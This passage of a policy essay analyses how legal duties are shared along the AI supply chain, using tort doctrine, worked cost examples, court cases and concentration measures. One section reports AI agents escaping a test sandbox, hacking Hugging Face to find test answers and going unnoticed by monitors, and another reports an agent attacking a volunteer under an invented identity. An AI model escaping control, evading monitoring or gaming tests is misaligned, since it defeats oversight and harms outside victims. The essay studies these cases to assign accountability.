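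Companies are useful as legal persons because they usually have assets that a court can reach and directors who can act for them. A law that made agents legal persons could similarly require each one to have insurance and a human representative before it starts. The insurance and the representative would help the hospital, but the law could require both from whoever launches the agent, without making the agent a person. Someone planning an attack would ignore the requirements in either case.

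Legal personality could also make matters worse for victims. The CFTC could hold the Ooki DAO's founders liable for its debts because an unincorporated association gave them no protection. If they had registered the DAO as a limited liability company, which Wyoming has allowed since 2021, they might have been able to argue that only the DAO owed the money. Registration still helps groups that want to obey the law by giving them an address, a representative and a way to sign contracts. But legal personality doesn't enable a program to understand moral reasons, so on the agency principle it wouldn't give the program any moral duties.

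### Before and after giving up control

A person can't have a duty to stop an agent that they have no means of stopping, but they may still have done something wrong earlier. The developer of the trading agent chose to launch it without an off switch. While the developer still had control, they had a duty to test the agent, limit what it could spend or keep a way to shut it down. Giving up control doesn't cancel a breach of that duty or the liability for what followed.

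Other duties begin or continue afterwards. The developer can publish what they know about the agent's weaknesses, warn likely victims and stop promoting it. Owners of the machines it runs on can unplug them, currency exchanges can refuse to convert its tokens, and social media companies can close its accounts. None of them needs to control the whole agent to do this.

If the law punished only people who maintain a system, developers could protect themselves by abandoning it early, with its flaws unrepaired. The law should instead require developers to justify giving up control. Orrick did something similar when he treated the Ooki handover's apparent purpose of avoiding regulation as a reason to expect further violations.

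Legislators can also require developers to keep some control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* mentions legislation that requires a DAO's smart contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". It warns that this may expose the contracts to sanctions again, because the 2024 ruling doesn't cover changeable code. Changeable code is useful to a regulator, but Almeida considers it dangerous because whoever can change a privacy tool can be forced to betray its users. The case for an off switch is much stronger for an agent that can break into computers than for a program that does one predictable thing.

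The danger of abuse is also smaller if no single person controls the switch. Nine people in different countries could hold keys, and any five could stop the agent. This would satisfy Hu and Rong's definition of a system without unilateral override, while still giving the police people to contact. The remaining weakness is that keyholders may lose interest or disappear. A developer could address this by making the agent's permission to spend money expire every month unless five keyholders renew it.

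## How accountability is divided along the supply chain

Suppose the police ask the nine keyholders to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital, and only four of them respond. Any one of the other five could have supplied the missing approval, but each can point out that the other four could have too. This is an example of the *problem of many hands*, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Unlike the keyholders, companies in an AI supply chain often don't know about one another or what they are supposed to do.

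### How far a company can see

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers worsen the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to something, because teams write software together and reuse parts from other teams. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that the problem has since become harder. A software company used to assemble the parts into a product that it then controlled. Now many of the parts are services that run on other companies' machines, and those companies can change them at any time.

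Some exam-monitoring software that universities buy relies on Amazon's facial recognition. Suppose the software keeps failing to recognize students with dark skin. The university sees the failures, but neither it nor the company that sold it the software has access to the model. Amazon has access, but it may not know that anyone is using its service for exams.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on risk assessments, because assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how its makers built it and how people use it, and often no single company knows both. The companies involved can also change from one use to the next. A camera system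 might send a picture to a second company only when it detects a face, and alert a third only if the second recognizes the person.

Failures are also hard to trace to their source. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can produce the same output from different inputs, so a bad answer doesn't show which supplier's data or component was at fault.

Companies benefit from some of this confusion. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers write contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming liability for what customers do with it. In Europe, providers also tend to describe themselves there as mere "processors" of personal data, a role with fewer legal duties, even when they use the data for their own purposes. The EU's top court looks at the facts, not the label, but someone has to sue or investigate first.

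Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how far companies can see along the supply chain. Regulation can also extend that horizon. The November rule on remote access requires a server builder to find out how a data center checks its own customers, and a builder that gets no answer has good reason not to sell.

### Engineers and the next person in the chain

Individual engineers have a similarly narrow view. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and looked for recurring themes. The interviewees worked at eight companies, ranging from startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 employees, at three universities, and on six open-source projects.

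The engineers consistently accepted that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was someone else's job. One compared the work to building a machine that makes pipes, whose maker can hardly stop a customer from using the pipes as gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from open-source parts, thought that the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed it. Even the technical lead at a company that makes virtual reality software for the defense industry, whose work was closer to the users, was relieved that program managers dealt with the customers so that the engineers didn't have to.

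Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. This is usually good engineering, but it also encourages engineers to see the consequences of their work as outside their responsibility. Managers can reinforce this. One participant had no time set aside for thinking about responsible AI, and nobody senior had asked for it.

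There were exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically. An engineer whose team was hired to track garment workers' movements saw in the videos that the workers were working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project low priority until the client left. Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that engineers pay more attention to a harm once the law has made dealing with it part of somebody's job.

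The interviews show how a safety duty can go unmet without anyone refusing it. If a law said only that "the AI industry" must prevent misuse, each of these engineers could sincerely expect the next person to do it. The sample of 27 people, 26 of them men, can't show how common these attitudes are.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They collected conditions that cause this from 15 papers, then refined them into a checklist of 20 through 27 interviews with technical, legal and social experts on AI. When they applied the checklist to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent wrote a public attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to an open-source project. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody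 could identify the person running it.

Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because this incident made it a good illustration, so the score of 17 is less striking than it sounds. "Impossible" also applies only to the current arrangement. If the website where the agent posted had been required to know who was running the agent, the volunteer would have had somebody to complain about. The checklist is therefore more useful as a list of things to change than as evidence that nobody can ever be accountable.

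### Four grounds for giving someone a duty

A law that assigns a duty has to choose among companies that can each argue for an exemption. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". It mainly discusses regulated businesses, such as banks, that use AI agents. The bank would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also look at the companies that built and adapted the agent. Microsoft, which develops and hosts AI models, funded the research, and would presumably prefer the bank's primary responsibility to regulators' scrutiny of developers.

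*Causal contribution* is the extent to which a company's conduct brought about the harm. The attacker who shut down the hospital needed a model, rented chips and electricity, so by this test alone nearly every supplier shares responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues would exclude suppliers who don't meaningfully affect the outcome. The electricity company is one, since any other could have supplied the same power. But the same argument seems to excuse the cloud company if any other cloud company would have accepted the attacker. It shouldn't escape paying for the damage because a rival would have behaved equally badly. Contribution is therefore more helpful for deciding who should pay afterwards than who should have acted.

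*Knowledge* has to include what a company should have found out. If only actual knowledge counted, companies would have a reason to learn as little as possible. A chipmaker, for example, might choose not to find out where its chips are. Lawyers disagree about how much anyone can foresee about AI agents. Reed and colleagues cite the view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that the legal test is only whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. This seems the better view. So many agents have now publicly exceeded their instructions that a company deploying one with internet access can foresee that it might go somewhere it shouldn't.

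*Control* is the power to change what happens. It depends heavily on how a developer releases a model. For example, a developer that has published the weights can no longer stop an attacker by closing their account. This dependence is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that policymakers consider the method of release when they allocate responsibilities.

The *cost of prevention* matters because several companies may have enough control to prevent the same harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in a case about a barge that sank in New York harbor. A tug's crew had set it adrift, but Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible because its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. According to Hand, an owner is negligent if

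B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. P × L is the expected harm. The formula considers one precaution at a time, but in a supply chain the value of a precaution depends on what everyone else has done.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to publish an open-weight model that is good at hacking, and the expected harm from misuse is $100 million. Three companies could reduce that harm. The developer could remove hacking material from the training data, which would cut the harm by 60% and cost $10 million. The host could make users register before downloading, which would cut it by 20% and cost $2 million. A cloud company could investigate customers who rent enough chips to run the model, which would cut it by 50% and cost $30 million. Assume each percentage applies to whatever harm is left after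 the others have acted.

| Who acts | Harm left | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Host | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Cloud company | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Host and cloud company | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Developer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Developer and host | 32 | 12 | **44** |
| Developer and cloud company | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 16 | 42 | 58 |

The best result is for the developer and the host to act and the cloud company to do nothing. Once the other two have acted, only 32 units of harm remain, and the cloud company's investigations would cost 30 and prevent only 16. If the cloud company were the only one to act, its investigations would be worthwhile, because they would prevent 50 units of harm at the same cost.

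If the developer does nothing, however, the host's registration still leaves harm of 80. The cloud company can then prevent 40 of that by spending 30, so it should. It therefore has a backup duty that takes effect when the developer fails to do its part.

A reserve duty works only if the cloud company can find out that the developer has failed, and the developer may be beyond its accountability horizon. Suppose it has to decide without knowing, and the probability that the developer has done nothing is p. If the host has acted, the investigations prevent on average:

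40p + 16(1 − p) = 16 + 24p

This exceeds 30 only when p is above about 58%. A regulator could spare the cloud company this guesswork by publishing a list of models whose developers had not taken the required precautions. The cloud company could then ask its large customers whether they were running any of those models.

The answer also depends on the size of the expected harm. If it were 200 and the costs stayed the same, 64 would remain after the developer and the host acted. The cloud company could prevent 32 of that by spending 30, so all three should act. This is an argument for placing duties on more of the chain as models become more dangerous.

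Nobody has figures this precise. Moonshot could measure how removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro affected test scores, but not how it affected crime. The cuts also may not multiply. If registration deters only casual users, and they can't do any damage with the model once its hacking material is removed, the host's precaution adds nothing to the developer's.

The calculation shows a problem with making every company in the chain pay an equal share of the damage. Once the developer has acted, the host's registration prevents 8 of harm. If five companies share the damage, the host saves only 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 by spending 2, so it won't take the precaution. If seven companies share it, the developer saves at most 60 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6 by spending 10, so it won't either. Each additional company weakens the incentive for the rest. A law can avoid this by making any company that skips a worthwhile precaution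 liable for all of the resulting damage. The calculation doesn't settle who should pay for the precautions, since the developer could reimburse the host.

### Liability for helping a wrongdoer

American courts don't usually make a company pay for a customer's wrongdoing just because the company could have prevented it cheaply. Two Supreme Court decisions show how much more the victim must prove.

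*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 New Year's Day attack in which a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that they had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and that failing to remove it did not amount to taking part in the attack. The Court said a company might still be liable if it sells something especially dangerous or provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, and cited an earlier case about a drug company that had sold enormous quantities of morphine to a small-town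 doctor.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. In about two years, Cox received more than 160,000 notices identifying their accounts. It disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in 2019, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. The music companies could prove this only by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or had offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly closed off other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

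The four grounds weigh fairly strongly against Cox. It knew which accounts were being used to break the law, it could disconnect them, and doing so would have cost it little more than the lost subscriptions. Cox still won because the Court treated intent as decisive.

A host that only knows some people misuse its models therefore seems fairly safe from this kind of lawsuit, at least compared with one that advertises models for breaking into hospitals. The cloud company in the earlier example is more exposed if it rents GPUs to the attacker after reading the police notice, because it would be helping a particular person it knew was planning a particular kind of attack, which is much closer to the morphine case. *Cox* is about copyright and wouldn't apply directly, though judges might borrow its reasoning.

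Neither decision stops a legislature from creating more specific duties. If a statute requires cloud companies to check their customers, a regulator can fine a company for skipping the checks without having to prove that it intended harm.

### Defective components

Under *product liability*, a manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

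Suppose a company sells a heating controller that uses another developer's AI model. The model makes a mistake, the boiler overheats, and a resident suffers burns. The resident can claim from the company that made the controller, and also from the model's developer if the model was defective and made the controller defective. Each can be liable for the full amount, so the two companies, rather than the resident, have to work out how to divide responsibility and payment between them.

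The developer can avoid liability if the defect was due to the controller's design. The maker of the chip inside is not liable if the chip correctly ran a bad model, because then the chip wasn't defective. If a hacker caused the accident by exploiting a security flaw in the controller, the manufacturer still owes the resident the same compensation. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if a company refuses. This should help victims who don't know what happened within the supply chain.

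The directive has large gaps as a way of enforcing safety duties. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The hospital in the earlier example therefore couldn't recover the cost of its shutdown. Free open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, which probably covers Apertus. A company that built Apertus into a product would then be liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. Moonshot would find it harder to claim the exemption, because it sells access to its models and requires large providers to sign commercial agreements.

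The hospital might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A hospital in Europe therefore depends on national law and may have to prove that a breach caused the output, which is difficult when many companies contributed to the system.

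### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, running them as agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found a way out and searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for the test answers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests.

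Some people at OpenAI saw warning signs well before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet and communicating with others through an improvised message board. On July 5, OpenAI's security staff dealt with a problem on the same system, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. The staff rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and a few days later they were inside Hugging Face.

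The problem of many hands can evidently occur within a single company. But OpenAI is a group agent with managers who could have required the first team to tell the second, so it is fair to ask what the company as a whole should have known. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and claims that the incident "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). That is hard to dispute if the law requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how good its models were at hacking.

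When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were or which model they used. The volunteer whom the anonymous OpenClaw agent attacked was in the same position. OpenAI's security alerts went off only on July 19, and its staff connected them to Hugging Face the next day. If they had not, there might have been nobody to hold accountable.

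The agents also passed through Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said that the company's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). The table shows how the four grounds apply to each organization.

| | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the agents with reduced safeguards | One team saw warning signs in May | Could stop the tests at any time | Low compared with the harm, since it already had monitoring tools |
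| Hugging Face | Had flaws that let the agents in | Noticed the intrusion, but not its source | Could repair its flaws and remove the agents | High, since it has to guard against every possible attacker |
| Modal's customer | Left a service open | Probably none | Could restrict access | Very low |
| Modal | Supplied the machines | Probably none beforehand | Could suspend the customer | Moderate, since it would have to check how customers set up their services |

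OpenAI has the clearest duty on every ground except perhaps the last, because adding a login would have been even easier for Modal's customer. But that login would have closed only one of the agents' routes. OpenAI used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in many of its other training runs, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident. OpenAI also found that the agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

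Hugging Face also had a duty to secure its service, since anyone who runs a public service has to expect attacks. It has since repaired the flaws, but they don't excuse OpenAI, just as a hospital's weak password doesn't excuse the person who breaks in.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). It is unclear whether this duty covered the Hugging Face breach. The duty applies only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also notes that the Act exempts testing before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,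 considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. One argument that it was reportable is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and may already have been on the market, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models as unreleased.

OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so the disagreement made no practical difference this time. It could matter a great deal if a company keeps its most dangerous models for internal use. Those models can evidently harm outsiders without reaching the market, so legislators should extend the duty to cover them.

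California also has a reporting law, SB 53. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) describes it as covering autonomous cyberattacks, but the statute is narrower than that suggests. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

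A duty to report achieves little without a duty to monitor, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the breach five days before OpenAI did. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in a separate incident, outside researchers found out first, according to The Next Web.

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the cost as significant, but unlike Hugging Face's, it resulted from the company's own mistakes.

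The EU's product liability rules wouldn't help Hugging Face because they compensate only individuals, not companies. It could sue OpenAI for negligence in the United States, although courts there often refuse compensation for purely financial losses.

California's lawsuit isn't designed to compensate Hugging Face either. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, which would go to public funds. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each occasion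 as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total about 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and arrive at a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This is a good argument for a law that applies to all of them, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's duty to control its own tests.

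OpenAI has since made that duty more specific. Under the rules it described in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on September 20. It says OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested the allegations. The alert also may not have been in the most severe category. If it was, OpenAI needs to find out who was on duty and whether that person had the authority to stop the run.

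## Judging the supply chain as a structure

OpenAI could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, so it can be held responsible. Other dangers come from the way companies depend on one another and can exist even when no company has made a mistake.

Suppose a city has three hospitals, and each uses an AI service to read emergency scans. Every such service fails on about one day in a hundred, although its provider takes reasonable care. When one hospital's service is down, ambulances go to the other two. If the hospitals use three different services that fail independently, the probability that all three are down on the same day is:

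0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

That is about once in 2,700 years. If all three hospitals instead choose the same service because it is the most accurate, they all lose it together on one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year. Each hospital's own risk is still 1%, so an inspector who visited them one at a time would find nothing to criticize. But the city is 10,000 times more likely to have a day when no hospital can read scans with AI.

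### Safety as a property of the whole

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of whole systems, and that parts that each work correctly can together cause an accident. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding made their sensors signal a touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still high above the ground. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact, so more reliable legs would not have prevented the loss.

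In Leveson's approach, safety depends on people at every level, from engineers to regulators, who set limits on what the parts may do together and get feedback on whether those limits hold. Nobody in the example city has this role. Each hospital monitors its own service and the provider monitors its own machines, but nobody is responsible for asking what happens if all three hospitals lose the service at once.

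### Young's account of structural injustice

Calling an arrangement unjust is different from calling it unsafe. A system could endanger everyone equally, or it could be quite safe and still leave most people at the mercy of a few. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) explains how an arrangement can be unjust even if no one person made it so.

Her main example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used many small factories and people working at home. Workers in the industry typically put in 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for less than the legal minimum wage. Some people are plainly to blame, such as managers who beat or cheat their workers, and Young wants them punished. But a factory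 owner may be close to bankruptcy and likely to lose the order if wages rise. The retailer doesn't own the factory, and the shopper only meant to buy a shirt. If activists get one factory closed, others are likely to open elsewhere.

According to Young, *structural injustice* exists when the combined actions of people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or plentiful resources. Most people contribute to it by following accepted rules, so lawyers who look for the person who departed from normal behavior will miss it.

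Parts of the AI supply chain may fit this definition. Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia* reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's latest plan for the chip industry, says Europe has no alternative to Nvidia. One could call this domination even if Nvidia treats its European customers well, since it could change its terms and they would have nowhere else to go. Still, Europe is rich enough to subsidize chipmakers, so its position differs from a garment worker's. People who label training data for low pay are a closer parallel.

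### Structural risk from AI

People often divide the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk, which comes from the way technology shapes the situations in which people make decisions. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Some historians think railroads contributed to the First World War in this way, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Interlocking timetables meant that an army had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure on governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves.

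Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if the harm would be about as likely even if one person or company behaved differently. The same change would make an accident or misuse much less likely. The attacker who can choose among thirty cloud companies is a good example of a structural risk, since a refusal by one of them changes almost nothing. The three hospitals are a mixed case. If one of them switched to another service, the chance of a total failure would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But that hospital has little reason to switch, because it would have to accept less accurate scans and its own service would fail as often as before.

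Calling a risk structural doesn't excuse the people who took it. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says the word suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, but one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples involves people who plainly were. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched them off because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. These pressures help explain why the engineers switched off the brakes, but don't make it acceptable. A company that replaced the engineers but kept the pressures might see it happen again.

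A change by one company is often not enough, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend rules that apply to everyone. Within a country, a regulator can enforce such rules if it has the staff and expertise. Enforcement between countries is harder because no body has authority over all of them.

### Measuring concentration

Before regulators can fix a structure, they need some way to tell how dangerous it is. Economists usually measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add the results. For three firms with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%:

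60² + 20² + 20² = 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.3. If the two smaller firms merged, the index would rise to 60² + 40² = 5,200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Cen and colleagues applied this index to their map of the AI supply chain. They started with 36 organizations that provide AI models, from OpenAI to smaller developers. For each month since November 2022, they searched Google for these names together with words such as "partnership" and "acquisition". They then used a language model to extract from the pages who had supplied, funded or owned whom. They checked 50 of these records by hand. Of these, 45 were correct on every point and one wrongly described an established relationship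 as a proposal. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the source page no longer existed. After merging duplicate names and removing organizations that rarely appeared, they had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links.

The table covers only established links between companies. It converts the researchers' scores to the 10,000-point scale.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | HHI | Equal companies that would give the same HHI |
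|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 360 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 260 | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 120 | 83 |
| All links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 200 | 51 |

Chips and computing are the most concentrated part of the chain, with a score of 540, which is what about 18 equal companies would score. The part has 740 companies. Its score is far below 1,800, the level above which the merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated, but that doesn't show the market is healthy, because Cen and colleagues count links, not sales. A cloud company's order for billions of dollars' worth of chips can count the same as a startup's order for a few dozen. Cen and colleagues say that revenue figures would probably show more concentration. According to The Indian Express (2026), Nvidia has more than half of the market for the GPUs in AI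 data centers. That share alone contributes more than 2,500 points, so that market is highly concentrated whatever the other firms' shares are. The link-based scores are therefore better for comparing parts of the chain than for judging whether any part is too concentrated.

They also conclude that concentration is rising, but the trend is less clear than they suggest. The top tenth's share of links has mostly grown since the end of 2023. However, they also report growth in the number of equal companies that would give the same HHI, which indicates falling concentration. Both can happen if many small companies with only one or two links join the network while the leaders' own shares shrink a little.

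The map also can't show much about injustice in Young's sense, because it records organizations but not individuals. It might show that a data company supplies OpenAI, but not what that company pays the people who label the data.

### Single points of failure

A concentrated market isn't always the most fragile part of a supply chain. Suppose seven cloud companies buy AI chips from one designer and three buy from another, but the same foundry makes both designers' chips. If the larger designer goes out of business, three cloud companies can still get chips, but if an earthquake destroys the foundry, none can. Yet ranking companies by their number of links would put the foundry below both designers, because it has only two direct customers.

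Cen and colleagues' figures have this problem. To find bottlenecks, they grouped companies that often deal with the same partners into clusters, then counted each company's links to other clusters. In chips and computing, Nvidia ranks first with 165 links and TSMC eighth with 27, although TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC ranks first on another of their measures, SpringRank, which takes account of who supplies whom and places companies higher the further upstream they are. SpringRank is a better guide to dependence, but a supplier can be far upstream and still easy to replace.

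A regulator could test this more directly by imagining each company removed in turn and counting how many others would lose something they couldn't replace within, say, six months. It would need data on spare capacity, stocks and contracts, which companies seldom publish, but it could require the largest ones to report this confidentially.

### Gaps in oversight and the ability to repair

A regulator could look for gaps by following one dangerous model through the supply chain and noting who has to check for danger at each step. For an open-weight model that is good at hacking, the steps are its release, its storage at a host, the removal of its safeguards and the rental of chips to run it. Under the EU and American rules described earlier, only some developers have a legal duty to check for danger, and only at release. An attacker could obtain the model and the chips without any supplier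 breaking a rule.

The ability to repair is easier to test. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once. For an open-weight model, the developer and the host could publish a harmless update and see how many known users installed it within a month. The test would miss privately shared copies, but it would give a rough idea of how many people would act on a serious warning.

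These measurements can't simply be added up, because improving one can worsen another. A single host carrying every open-weight model would be the easiest place to check models and warn users, but it would also be a single point of failure.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

This conflict became real in September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase would bring much of the supply chain under one owner. Nvidia designs most of the chips and collects data from some of the data centers that use them. It has stakes in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, and in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. It has also released more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face and is the platform's largest contributor.

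This has some advantages for accountability. Hugging Face could already be given duties, but a regulator that wanted it to test popular models would soon be dealing with a much richer company. Huang has said publicly that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, so critics can at least quote him. Nvidia could also combine what it learns as a chipmaker with what it learns as a host, which would make it harder to claim that it couldn't see the rest of the chain.

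American courts, though, don't normally hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's conduct just because it owns the subsidiary. Under the current plan, Hugging Face would remain independent. That should reassure Nvidia's competitors, but it would also let Nvidia say that decisions about dangerous models are not its own. A legislature that wanted to hold Nvidia responsible for the platform would have to write that into law.

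The disadvantage is that Hugging Face's users, most of whom already depend on Nvidia for chips, would depend on it even more. Huang has promised that users won't need Nvidia's chips. Commentators quoted by The Indian Express point out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on Hugging Face run fastest on its own hardware. Nvidia also earns more when more people run open models, so it has a reason to hesitate before removing a popular one.

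Events in November showed how much can depend on one person. Huang, who had campaigned for open-weight models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* describes developers' worries that his successor might not share his enthusiasm. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had to assure users that its work would continue. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and he returned on December 1.

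Competitors may decide not to take the risk. When SpaceX bought the maker of the programming tool Cursor, OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor. If other chipmakers and model developers left Hugging Face for similar reasons, the network would depend less on Nvidia, but any safety checks there would cover fewer models.

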